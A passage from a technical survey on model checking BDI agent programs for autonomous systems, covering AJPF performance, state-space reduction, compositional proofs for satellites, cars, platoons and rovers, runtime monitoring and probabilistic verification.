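AJPF is slow because it runs the agent's interpreter on Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which is itself a program running on an ordinary virtual machine. Whenever the interpreter matches plans, tests context conditions or updates an intention, Java PathFinder has to simulate every low-level instruction involved.

AJPF was much slower than Spin at checking the rubbish-collecting robots program, in which one robot finds rubbish on a grid and carries it to another, which burns it. In the three checks of this program, all for the same property, Spin examined about 5,100 states per second and AJPF examined fewer than one. The states are not equivalent, because AJPF usually records one only after a whole reasoning cycle, but Spin also finished about 500 times faster.

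The time per state also varies greatly within AJPF. The extended aircraft program had 343 states and took 13 seconds, while VEC123's Executive had 365 and took nearly two hours. Different computers are unlikely to explain most of this 500-fold difference. The amount of code run between states probably matters more. In the satellite checks, AJPF generated new states much more slowly when the agent had to draw many logical conclusions from its beliefs.

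### One leader and four satellites

To find out whether a faster checker would help, Dennis and colleagues separated generating an agent's states from checking a property. The program they checked was a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for them to respond. In place of the satellites' own programs, the model used an environment that could deliver or withhold their messages each time the leader acted.

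The first of the six properties was □¬B bad, "the leader never believes that something bad has happened". The next four properties kept this requirement but added assumptions, one satellite at a time. For satellite 1, the assumption was

□(B informed(ag1) → ◇B maintaining_pos(ag1))

This means that whenever the leader believes it has told satellite 1 its position, it eventually believes that the satellite is maintaining that position. The sixth property added an assumption about forming a square. Any program that satisfies the first property also satisfies the five longer ones, so checking those could not reveal anything more about a correct leader. The researchers chose them to test how the tools performed on increasingly complex formulas.

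They checked each property with AJPF alone. They then had AJPF generate the model without checking it, and exported the result to Spin.

| Property | AJPF alone | Generating the model for Spin | Spin's own work | Total with Spin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s | 13 min 9 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
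| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s | 18 min 29 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

Spin needed only seconds, but generating the model took about as long as the whole check in AJPF. Exporting a model to check a single property therefore saved almost no time. Generation was also slower for longer properties, even though the agent program stayed the same. At each step, the interpreter has to test every belief the property mentions, and the first property mentions one belief while the fifth mentions nine.

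AJPF alone could not check the sixth property because it ran out of stack memory while building the property's automaton. Exporting the model solved this because a separate program could build the automaton for Spin.

An earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, reports the same experiment on a laptop with the same specifications. AJPF took only 5 to 9 minutes per property, and exporting was slightly faster for all five properties that AJPF could check alone. Exporting had no such advantage in the later paper, so these small differences are not good evidence that either method is faster. In both papers, generating the model takes nearly all the time and AJPF fails on the sixth property.

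### Reusing the model

Exporting saves much more time when several properties share a model. *Model Checking of vGOAL* notes that AJPF normally explores the whole state space again for each property. In the later satellite experiment, checking the first five properties separately took 80 minutes and 29 seconds. Generating the sixth model, which contains all the beliefs the other properties need, took 22 minutes and 3 seconds. Adding Spin's times for all six properties brings the total to about 23 minutes. This total is calculated from the published times, and Spin might take slightly longer on the larger set of beliefs.

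A reusable model has to include states that a check of one property could skip. For example, when AJPF checks that an event eventually happens, it can stop exploring a branch once the event occurs. Dennis and colleagues exported a model of the extended aircraft program to another checker, PRISM. The model had 408 states and took 19 seconds to generate, while AJPF alone needed 343 states and 13 seconds for a similar but simpler property. The exported model also records only beliefs, goals and actions chosen in advance, so a property about anything else requires a new model, as does any change to the program.

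### Removing irrelevant plans

Property-based slicing makes a smaller program for each property by removing plans, or parts of plans, that cannot affect whether the property holds. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues presented an early algorithm for AgentSpeak in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*. Winikoff and colleagues, who developed a more precise method for Gwendolen, report that a later version of the AgentSpeak algorithm cut the time for one check by 61%.

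They first tried their method on the cruise control program, to check the property that the car accelerates only if it believes this is safe. Two plans that only brake and one that only maintains speed don't affect this property, so the method removed them. It also removed unnecessary steps from some of the remaining six plans, including three that wait for a condition to change. Checking time fell from 12.4 to 5.3 seconds.

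The older and newer methods each reduced the satellite program from 35 plans to 24. The older method did not change the checking time. The newer one could also remove steps from the plans it kept, which reduced the number of states from 117,554 to 67,670 and the checking time from about 38 minutes to about 27.

Slicing can subtly change how an agent behaves. If a Gwendolen agent has a goal but no applicable plan for it, the interpreter enters a tight loop and stops checking for new percepts. The three waiting plans in the cruise control program prevent this, so the new method keeps them as empty plans. The older method removed them, along with the rule that drops a goal once the agent has achieved it. Checking this program took slightly less time with the older method, at 5.1 seconds, but the result is of little use if the sliced agent behaves differently from the original.

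Winikoff and colleagues explain why each of their steps should preserve the result, but leave a full proof to future work. They also did some of the steps by hand. Until someone completes the proof, slicing weakens AJPF's advantage of checking the program that will run.

### Ignoring the order of independent steps

Suppose two agents each carry out a sequence of five steps, and neither agent's steps affect the other's. The steps can occur in 252 orders, which together pass through 36 states. If the property being checked does not depend on the order either, a checker can use partial order reduction to follow just one order, which passes through 11 states.

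Java PathFinder already does a version of this by combining instructions that affect only one thread into a single transition. The AJPF times above therefore include any time this saves, which the sources don't measure separately. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a tool that automatically applies partial order reduction to more general models of several agents, but not to BDI programs. The user has to specify which agents and statements matter, because the reduced model is only suitable for questions about those.

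Partial order reduction does not help if the order in which agents act affects what they do. For example, when two robots reach for the same drum, the one that moves first gets it.

### Coarser beliefs and fewer simultaneous inputs

Replacing exact values with broader categories can reduce the number of cases to check far more. With eight other yes-or-no beliefs, a fuel reading from 0 to 200 whole litres allows 51,456 sets of beliefs, while "enough fuel" allows only 512. But someone then has to show that the software outside the agent sets the threshold correctly. The agent also needs other information to choose between two routes when it has enough fuel for either.

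A checker can sometimes ignore a value without affecting the result. The satellite agent receives the name of a movement plan from its control software and passes the name back without examining it, so the researchers could use the single name `plan` for every movement plan. This would not have been safe if the agent had used the name to choose its next step.

Tools can do some of this simplification. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, present one that removes variables the user selects. It works on the description of each agent, so it does not have to generate all the states first. The tool takes general models of agents as input, so a BDI program would first have to be modelled in that form.

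Engineers can also have the agent poll its subsystems in turn, as VEC123's Executive does. If seven subsystems can each change a yes-or-no report at the same time, there are 128 combinations at each step, compared with two possible answers when the agent asks only one subsystem. The saving depends on whether the agent keeps the answers. If it deletes each answer after dealing with it, it may return to an earlier state, but if it stores all seven, it can still end up with 128 different sets of beliefs.

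Polling does not make the check less accurate if the real agent also polls, but it may make the agent slower to respond. For example, a warning about another aircraft might have to wait while the agent polls for weather data.

### Checking one agent at a time

Checking agents separately avoids multiplying their states. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, a search robot looks for people in a collapsed building and a lifting robot clears the rubble. The researchers proved two properties separately:

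- If the search robot believes it has found someone, it eventually sends a message to the lifting robot.
- If the lifting robot receives such a message, it eventually believes the person is free.

If every message arrives, it follows that whenever the search robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot eventually believes that person is free. A theorem prover can confirm this last step without exploring the robots' combined states.

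The researchers used the same approach for the satellites. When they checked that the leader could form a line, its program had 1,381 states, and the program of a satellite taking the middle position had 472. One leader and four such satellites would have at most about 69 trillion combinations of these states. Many of these would never occur, but the figure shows why the researchers did not check all five programs together.

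However, the result depends on assumptions about how the agents interact. The leader's check assumed that each satellite would eventually report that it was in position. A satellite's check supports this assumption only if planning and movement succeed, and someone still has to justify assuming that messages arrive. The researchers identified the possible messages by reading the agents' programs, so their results do not cover corrupted messages or an unknown agent that sends false ones. If the programs change, someone has to check that the list of messages is still complete.

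### Building a checker on the interpreter

*Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk, 2010) describes a checker that uses the agent's own interpreter to generate the next states and records which ones it has visited. The checker can therefore work directly with the agent's beliefs and goals, without simulating a Java machine that runs the interpreter instruction by instruction.

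The disadvantage is that the developers have to provide features that established model checkers already have. *Model Checking of vGOAL* describes the checker as much less efficient than advanced tools because it did nothing to reduce the number of states. Researchers later adapted slicing and partial order reduction for the agent language GOAL, which they used to test both methods.

### How much would a faster tool help?

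Some of the limits in these studies come from AJPF. It generates each state slowly, normally starts again for every property, and could not build an automaton that another program built within seconds. Spin searched 333,413 states in 65 seconds, so exhaustive checking can go well beyond what is practical in AJPF, at least once someone has translated the agent into a suitable model.

Even with a better tool, checking time would grow exponentially with the number of percepts. If checking time is proportional to the number of input combinations, each extra yes-or-no percept doubles it. A checker 500 times as fast as AJPF could then handle only about nine more percepts in the same time. To handle many more, engineers would have to reduce the number of combinations, for example by checking agents separately or giving them coarser beliefs.

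The published checks do not show the practical limit. A 100-plan agent with few inputs might be easier to check than a 10-plan agent that can receive 20 independent reports at once. To find the limit, researchers would need to vary the number of inputs, simultaneous intentions and plans separately, on the same computer, until the checks no longer finished.

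## What does a proof about the agent say about the whole machine?

A proof about a BDI agent covers only the agent's choices. To extend the result to the whole machine, engineers must also show that the agent's beliefs are true and that the machine carries out the agent's commands. Researchers have tried this for satellites, cars and rovers, usually by including these conditions as assumptions in the theorem and checking some of them with other tools.

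### Numbers below, choices above

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* describes a satellite with layered control. Feedback controllers at the bottom continuously adjust the thrusters, while a Gwendolen agent at the top makes discrete choices, such as whether to switch to another fuel line. An abstraction engine between them turns sensor readings into beliefs and the agent's commands into instructions for the controllers. Another component does calculations for the agent, such as planning a path to a new position.

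If a fuel line ruptures, the layers respond in turn:

1. A sensor reports a drop in fuel pressure.
2. The abstraction engine adds the belief that thruster x is broken.
3. The agent selects its plan for a broken thruster and asks for a different fuel line.
4. The abstraction engine passes this on as an instruction to change the valves.

The agent never handles the pressure reading itself, so a model checker can examine its choices without a model of fuel or orbits.

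Engineers could instead describe the software and the physics together as a hybrid automaton, a model in which each state has equations for how quantities such as position change over time. The researchers give several reasons against this. Tools for hybrid automata handle complicated decisions poorly. The tools also cannot easily check the decision-making alone, because the values possible in one state depend on those in the state before. Finally, the result applies to a model of the software, whereas a regulator would want evidence about the program itself.

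They also object that any model of the physical world contains assumptions that are hard to find. Checking the agent against every combination of inputs instead lets them state the remaining assumptions explicitly in the theorem. The researchers add that the agent often replaces a human operator, so it makes sense to ask whether it would choose as a competent operator would with the same information.

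The requirement then changes from □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", to one about the agent's beliefs. The researchers write it as □B¬bad but describe it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which would be □¬B bad. An agent with no belief either way satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad, so anyone relying on such a proof should check which one it establishes.

### A crash that breaks no rule

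The proof guarantees that the agent never makes a choice the property forbids, even if its beliefs are false, as long as those beliefs arrive as the environment model allows and the machine carries out commands as assumed.

The cruise control agent in the same paper shows why this matters. The researchers proved

□(A accelerate → B safe)

which means that the car accelerates only if the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Other software calculates whether the distance is safe.

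Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The rear car checks the distance once a second and can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared between checks. If the front car brakes just as the rear car starts to accelerate, the rear car travels 30.5 metres before it reacts, reaches 31 metres per second and needs another 96.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 90 metres. The gap must therefore be more than 36.6 metres.

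Suppose the gap is 20 metres, but a dirty radar reports 50. The software gives the agent the belief `safe`, the agent accelerates, the front car brakes and the cars collide. The agent believed `safe` every time it accelerated, so the verified property held throughout.

The researchers designed their proof to fit with an earlier one by Loos and colleagues. That proof used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to show that cars following a safe-distance rule do not collide. The agent also had other goals, such as driving at the speed limit. A second version overtook on the right and returned to the left lane, as the UK Highway Code requires, and the researchers proved that it changed lane only when it believed this was safe. Together, the proofs cover the physics of the safe-distance rule and show that the agent follows it, but neither covers the radar.

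### From beliefs to facts

In a simpler example from the paper, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. Model checking established that if the robot never believes it can see a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that it actually finds the person, the researchers added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it can see a person exactly when they are in the same square.
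- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

Suppose the robot never believed it could see the person. The model-checked result implies that it would eventually believe it was in the person's square. The second assumption implies that it would really be there, and the first that it would then believe it could see the person, which contradicts the supposition. So the robot must at some point believe it can see the person, and the first assumption then implies that they are in the same square. An automated prover confirmed the argument, which fails without the third assumption because the person could keep moving to squares the robot had just left.

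The satellite results have the same form, with weaker conclusions where the assumptions are weaker.

| What the researchers assumed | What they proved about the satellite's agent |
|---|---|
| It receives a plan when it asks for one, and carrying out the plan leads it to believe it is in position | It eventually believes it is holding its position |
| Carrying out a plan always succeeds, but it may not receive one | It eventually believes it is in position, or it never believes it has a plan |
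| Planning succeeds, but thrusters may break | It eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken |
| Planning and movement succeed, and any fault in thruster x can be fixed by changing its fuel line | It eventually believes it is holding its position |

The last result allows only thruster x to fail, because adding similar assumptions about the other two made the property's automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. All four conclusions are about the agent's beliefs, so someone would have to show that the position sensors are accurate before concluding that the satellite really is in position.

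The researchers tested the complete system separately. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent caused hardware faults at chosen moments. In the laboratory, people pushed the test satellites off course by hand. These tests exercised the layers that the proofs left out, but only in the situations tested.

### Joining a platoon

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver controls the first vehicle and software drives the vehicles behind it. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, gave each vehicle a layered controller with a Gwendolen agent. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle goes through these steps:

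1. It asks the leader for permission.
2. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. Once the gap is open, the leader sends its agreement, and the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The automatic speed control takes over, followed by the automatic steering once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one in front.
5. The leader has the spacing reduced to about 5 metres.

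AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon and could not express deadlines, so the researchers split the verification. They used AJPF to check the agent's actual code, which took about 12 hours. One result was that an agent with the goal of joining never starts a lane change if it never believes the leader has agreed.

The platoon as a whole was checked with Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks. Uppaal took under three seconds to check properties of a simplified leader and three followers. One property was that whenever a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, the gap is already open. Together with the result about the agent, this implies that no vehicle starts to join before there is room for it.

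Kamali and colleagues also proved that these two kinds of result can be combined. AJPF's environment model replaces "the message arrives within three seconds" with "the message eventually arrives". This looser model allows every run that the timed version allows, and more, so a property of the agent that holds in it also holds with realistic timing. The Uppaal model reduces each agent to its inputs and outputs. The researchers assume that the agent's reasoning takes almost no time, so omitting it does not affect the deadlines. The method also requires that no property mixes beliefs with deadlines, as in "within five seconds, the vehicle believes it has started".

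The theorem applies only if the simplified agents behave like the real ones. The researchers wrote the Uppaal models by hand, then checked formulas describing the models' behaviour against the agent's code. This is good evidence of a match, but they acknowledge that generating the models automatically would be stronger evidence. The combined result also depends on reliable messages, because AJPF checked what the agent does when it believes the leader has agreed, while Uppaal checked what is true when the leader has in fact agreed. A forged message could make a vehicle change lane when there is no gap.

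Some of the published timings are also inconsistent. Uppaal confirmed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. But the paper gives 5 to 15 seconds for changing the spacing, 15 to 25 for changing lane and 5 to 15 for closing up on the vehicle in front. These add up to 30 to 70 seconds for joining, which involves two changes of spacing, and 20 to 40 for leaving. The published totals would follow if each change of spacing took 15 to 25 seconds, so the spacing figure may be a misprint.

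The verified agent also had no procedures for handling communication delays. When the researchers added procedures for keeping the platoon safe during a short delay and dissolving it after a long one, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The proof therefore doesn't cover communication delays, when a platoon would particularly need good decisions. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about space, which distinguishes the road a vehicle needs to operate safely from the road it has claimed for a lane change.

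### Different tools for different parts of a rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. The agent patrolled a few waypoints, skipping any with high radiation, and was meant to keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. The researchers used a different verification method for each part of the system.

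| Part | Method | Example of what they checked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF | If the rover sets off for waypoint A, it eventually believes it is there |
| The link between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny | The agent selects no actions until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A request to move the arm eventually gets a result |
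| Wind and radiation readings | Runtime monitors | The readings are positive, and low readings count as "Fine" |

Cardoso and colleagues did not link these results in a single framework, leaving that to future work. Each result can also be weaker than it looks. One of their Dafny conditions requires the software to label a waypoint "Fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5. Software that labelled every waypoint "Fine" would also satisfy this condition. Protecting the rover requires proving the converse as well, that any waypoint labelled "Fine" has wind and radiation below 5.

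Contracts are one way to connect such results. Under a contract, if a component's inputs satisfy an assumption, the component eventually produces an output that satisfies a guarantee. Two contracts can be chained if the first component's guarantee implies the second's assumption.

Dennis describes how researchers used contracts for a search-and-rescue rover with two agents, one choosing where to go and the other carrying out routes. They checked the agents with AJPF and modelled the route planner in Event-B, a proof-based method. From the contracts, they proved that if every available route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually has a plan to reach the charger, unless no route to the charger exists. However, AJPF had checked the first agent only for particular positions, while its contract covers any position, so a further argument is needed to show that the agent meets its contract.

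*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) presents contracts for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for connecting robot software. The main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear store and must return to the entrance if radiation is too high. The rules for combining contracts are still applied by hand, but a tool turns each contract's guarantee into a monitor that checks the component as it runs.

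These monitors do not check assumptions. This rarely matters between two connected components, because one component's assumption should follow from the other's guarantee. But no component guarantees conditions in the surroundings, such as the weather or the state of the floor, so the researchers suggest adding monitors for assumptions about them.

### When the world leaves the model

A runtime monitor is a program that compares events with a specification while the system runs. It examines only the current run, so it can be much faster than a model checker, and it can stay on the machine after deployment.

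For the cruise control agent, Dennis and colleagues assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. They wrote these assumptions as a trace expression, which defines the sequences of events that may occur. A tool generated AJPF's environment model from the expression. The monitor uses the same expression to check whether each arriving event is allowed next, and reports a violation if not. Because the model and the monitor share one expression, nobody has to keep two versions of the assumptions consistent.

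The assumptions also made checking faster. For one property about braking, they reduced the number of states from 4,906 to 1,677 and the time from about 32 minutes to about 8. In exchange, the researchers would have to monitor later whether the assumptions held.

When a monitor reports a violation, the proof no longer applies, but the agent's next choice is not necessarily wrong. The original cruise control program, for example, was also correct without restrictions on the driver, so it would have kept its guarantee. Dennis lists three possible responses: record the violation for later analysis, hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode. Recording the violation doesn't help during the current journey, and a handover works only if somebody is ready to take control. A fail-safe mode needs its own safety argument, because stopping on a motorway can cause a crash.

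A monitor can also miss a false belief. In the dirty radar example, the monitor would receive the report `safe` and then observe the car accelerating, which its specification allows. To detect the error, it would need another source of information, such as a second distance sensor.

Other researchers have monitored assumptions without BDI agents. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combines Uppaal models with a monitor that checks whether the design assumptions still hold. In its evaluation, the system stayed safe in more situations than those assumptions covered. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor generated from the robot's task specification. At each step, the monitor uses a logic solver to test whether the robot's action and the inputs before and after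 it are consistent with each assumption.

In *Safe-ROS*, the inspection robot's one-plan agent can override the navigation software as a fail-safe. In simulation, the agent often had to stop the robot, even after Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe routes. The override was useful, but in this prototype the agent and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so a scanner fault could mislead both. Benjumea and colleagues write that a final version should separate the two systems, ideally with different processors and redundant sensors.

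A successful check can also establish very little. Their published environment model can give the agent the belief `stopped`, but never `too_close`. If that model is complete, the agent never had a reason to use its only plan, and the property "if it believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped" held trivially, because the agent never believed it was too close. With a single plan, a reader can see that the property would hold even if the agent could form that belief, but in a larger program the same omission could hide a serious fault.

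### What could a regulator use?

After a crash, investigators would want to know whether the agent chose badly or had a false belief. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck and colleagues propose sending all of a robot's information through a central unit that contains a BDI agent and an "Explainer". The Explainer would store raw sensor data, the resulting beliefs and the reason for each choice of plan. For the car with the dirty radar, this record would show a reading of 50 metres next to the belief `safe`.

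The Explainer would also answer questions about what the robot would refuse to do. For example, a nuclear inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. The inspector could then test a rule without risking the robot, but only on the instructions they thought to try. The researchers proposed this architecture but left building it to future work.

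Regulators have shown some signs of interest in this kind of transparency. Staff from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's civil nuclear regulator, helped write an earlier set of principles for autonomous robots. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, these recommend that autonomous components be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". This recommendation favours BDI agents, but it is a principle for designers and does not commit the regulator to accepting a model-checking result.

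Benjumea and colleagues cite the standard IEEE 7009-2024, which sets out principles for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, and further work on how such systems should intervene when something abnormal happens. They consider *Safe-ROS* consistent with this work. But they point out that neither their operating system nor the software container they used had been verified to functional safety standards, so a proof about the agent would be only part of the evidence needed.

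The Law Commission noted in 2024 that unmanned aircraft lacked design standards. Without them, manufacturers had no agreed place to submit a proof about the agent. None of the satellite, car, platoon or rover studies reports that a regulator has accepted agent verification as certification evidence.

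## What do probabilities and machine-checked proofs add?

Model checking with AJPF can show that an agent always responds correctly to a belief, but not how often a faulty sensor leaves the agent without that belief. Probabilistic model checkers can calculate this if given the failure rates. Proof assistants, which check a mathematical proof step by step, can in principle cover agents with too many states to search.

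### A radar that misses one aircraft in ten

An ordinary model checker can check the property "whenever a collision is coming, the aircraft eventually takes evasive action". If the environment model lets the radar miss another aircraft even once, the checker reports a counterexample, and the report is the same whether the radar misses one aircraft in ten or one in a billion. If the model assumes a perfect radar, the property holds, but the analysis no longer accounts for misses.

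A Markov chain can represent the difference. It is a model in which every transition has a probability and the next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker computes the total probability of the runs that satisfy a property.

Dennis and colleagues tried this with the three-plan aircraft program mentioned earlier. They made its radar 90% reliable and exported the model from AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The probabilities are in the environment model, not in the Gwendolen program. In that model, a piece of Java code chooses between reporting the collision and reporting nothing. AJPF explores both options and labels each transition with its probability.

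The exported chain has 16 states and branches at state 3:

- With probability 0.9, it moves to state 4, and the agent learns of the collision. States 5 and 6 follow with certainty, and by state 6 the aircraft has taken evasive action.
- With probability 0.1, it moves to state 11. The collision is still coming, but the radar has not reported it, so the aircraft does not evade.

The researchers asked PRISM for

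P=? [□(P collision → ◇A evade)]

The first P denotes the probability to be computed, while the second is AJPF's operator for what is perceptible in the environment. Only the first branch satisfies the property, so the probability is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9. PRISM also gave 0.9 for the 22-plan program with an aircraft and air traffic control.

In both cases PRISM returned the number the researchers put in, which is good evidence that the export works but adds no information about the aircraft. The calculation is more useful when several chances combine. If an aircraft meets ten others and gets one independent radar reading of each, it evades all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A second independent reading would raise its chance of noticing any one aircraft to 99%. But if dirt on the radar causes both misses, the second reading doesn't help. PRISM uses whichever assumption the programmer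 built in.

Dennis and colleagues were interested in more complicated cases, such as a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot uses the person's gaze and hand position to decide whether to let go, and the researchers wanted to know the probability that it drops the leg.

### A mine-hunting boat described in English

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, generate the PRISM model directly from a document that describes the agent and its surroundings in sEnglish, a restricted form of English for programming. This avoids the slow step of running the agent inside AJPF. For example, the line "Sea state is too high" ends with a probability of 0.5, an average delay of 10 reasoning cycles and a variance of 0. The conversion takes tens of milliseconds.

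Izzo and colleagues also simplified the agent into what they call a Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA). A Jason agent handles one event and performs one action per cycle, so its model must also represent the events and actions still waiting. A LISA agent handles every event and advances every active plan in each cycle, which needs fewer states. However, two plans can then issue conflicting commands at once. The researchers suggest using PRISM to compute the maximum probability that the agent tries to go left and right at the same time.

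If at most one plan ever fits each event, the agent and its surroundings form a Markov chain. Otherwise they form a Markov decision process, which leaves some choices open, and the checker can find the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of making them. Giving every plan a different triggering condition does not always produce a Markov chain, although Izzo and colleagues state that it does. For example, a plan for "obstacle, if it is raining" and one for "obstacle, if it is dark" have different conditions, but both apply to an obstacle on a rainy night.

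One example is a boat with 10 plans that searches an area for mines. In rough seas it stops and waits for instructions from its operators. There is a 0.6 probability that they tell it to continue and a 0.4 probability that they tell it to abort. If the boat misses part of the area, it can go back immediately or at the end of the mission.

| Version of the boat's program | States | Chance of completing the mission within 100 steps |
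|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 63.9% |
| Markov decision process, worst case | 270,268 | 63.6% |

PRISM took about 38 seconds to build each model and two seconds to answer the question. This is much faster than AJPF, but the models leave out the details of a full BDI interpreter. The paper gives no source for the probabilities, so the boat's 64% is only an illustration. It also doesn't report the best-case result for the decision process, so we cannot tell how much the timing of the return trip matters.

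Izzo and colleagues propose that the boat could use the same model during a mission. Whenever several plans applied, it would start the model from its current beliefs, calculate each plan's chance of success and choose the best. Two seconds per question would be fast enough to decide when to search a patch of seabed again, but not to avoid a collision. The case study doesn't test this proposal.

### Three robots in a warehouse

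vGOAL is a specification language based on GOAL. A specification lists each agent's beliefs and goals, the rules for choosing actions, the effects of those actions and the safety requirements. It can also give each action a probability of success. *Model Checking of vGOAL* describes a translator that starts from the initial beliefs and goals and uses vGOAL's own decision procedure to find every possible next state, until no new ones appear. The result is a transition system, a map of states and the steps between them.

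The translator can pass this map to NuSMV, a checker for yes-or-no properties. It can also add the probabilities to produce a Markov chain for Storm, a probabilistic checker. For each step, it multiplies the probabilities of the actions involved, then scales the results so that the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. This makes free choices random, so if an agent could take either of two actions and the specification gave no probability for them, each would get 50%, even if the real agent always preferred one.

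The test case is a warehouse where three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. A fourth agent reserves locations for them so they don't collide. Any action can fail, and one kind of movement error crashes the robot's system. The researchers checked whether the robots could finish without errors and whether their battery levels and locations were always safe.

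| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model | NuSMV's check | Storm's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min | 36 min |

As with AJPF, generating the model took most of the time. The number of states grew 25-fold, but the time to generate them grew 277-fold. For both properties, Storm checked only whether the probability was above 0 or equal to 1, so these tests don't show how likely a delivery was to fail.

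The researchers also devised a faster search for errors. It checks each robot alone with its full list of deliveries, then all three together with one delivery each, in all eight combinations of pick-up stations. For the larger case above, this took 25 minutes instead of more than seven hours. Any error it finds is real, but it can miss others. For example, two robots might block each other only when one starts its second delivery while the other is finishing its first.

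The choice of checker can also determine whether a check succeeds. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet tried five checkers on the decision rules of a pylon-inspection drone, which covered 221,184 combinations of inputs. The rules were not a BDI program. Only NuSMV and Alloy could verify every property.

### Which product should the robot pack first?

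Researchers in Glasgow used probabilities to compare ways for an agent to choose its next step. They worked with CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a BDI language with failure handling. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents with bigraphs*, had represented CAN agents as bigraphs, which are diagrams of shapes that can be nested and linked. Rewriting rules describe how the diagram changes. For example, one rule moves a waiting event into the agent's set of intentions. A tool applies the rules repeatedly to generate every state the agent can reach.

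In *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (2023), Archibald, Calder and colleagues added probabilities to the rules and used PRISM to analyse a robot that packs two products before they spoil. The first product spoils after 10 steps of the robot's program and the second after 14. The robot prefers a cheap wrapping, which breaks 10% of the time, to a premium one, which never breaks.

| How the robot chooses which product to work on | Both packed | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
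|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more urgent | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First come, first served (the second arrived first) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One step on each in turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At random, favouring the more urgent | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, but giving way once a product is packed or spoiled | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| The same, but favouring the product with less time to spare | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

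The random strategies give each product a weight. Let *d* be the number of steps before the product spoils and *p* the number of steps the robot has spent on it. The first random strategy uses the weight 1/(d + p)³. At the start, the weights are 1/10³ and 1/14³, so the robot picks the first product 73% of the time. Every step reduces *d* for both products but increases *p* only for the one the robot is working on, so the other product's weight rises.

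The best strategy also subtracts the number of steps that packing should take, to get the time to spare. If packing took eight steps, the two products would start with two and six steps to spare, and the robot would pick the product with two 96% of the time.

Archibald and colleagues conclude that agents should be able to choose at random, and that the choice of intention matters more than the choice of plan. Randomising the choice of wrapping raised the best result only from 0.97 to 0.98. But the best strategy also used more information than the fixed ones, and they did not test a robot that always works on the product with the least time to spare. The improvement over the fixed strategies may therefore have little to do with randomness.

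They then raised the cheap wrapping's failure rate from 10% to 90%. When the robot always chose the more urgent product, its chance of packing the first product fell from over 90% to below 40%, whereas the best strategy's success rate fell by no more than 20%. One reason is that switching between products more often left the robot unable to use the cheap wrapping, so it had to use the premium wrapping. The model doesn't count the extra cost.

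The later paper *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) leaves the agent's choices open in a Markov decision process and uses the model checker to find a strategy that maximises the chance of success. Beliefs can also be uncertain. The agent stores one number for the evidence in favour of each belief and another for the evidence against, and holds the belief if the first is larger. The paper's example is a submarine that inspects a pipeline. The submarine sees a wider area when it is far from the seabed but identifies things less accurately, and it is more likely to get seaweed in its thrusters when it is close. A tool called CAN-verify translates the agent program automatically.

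### Proof by induction

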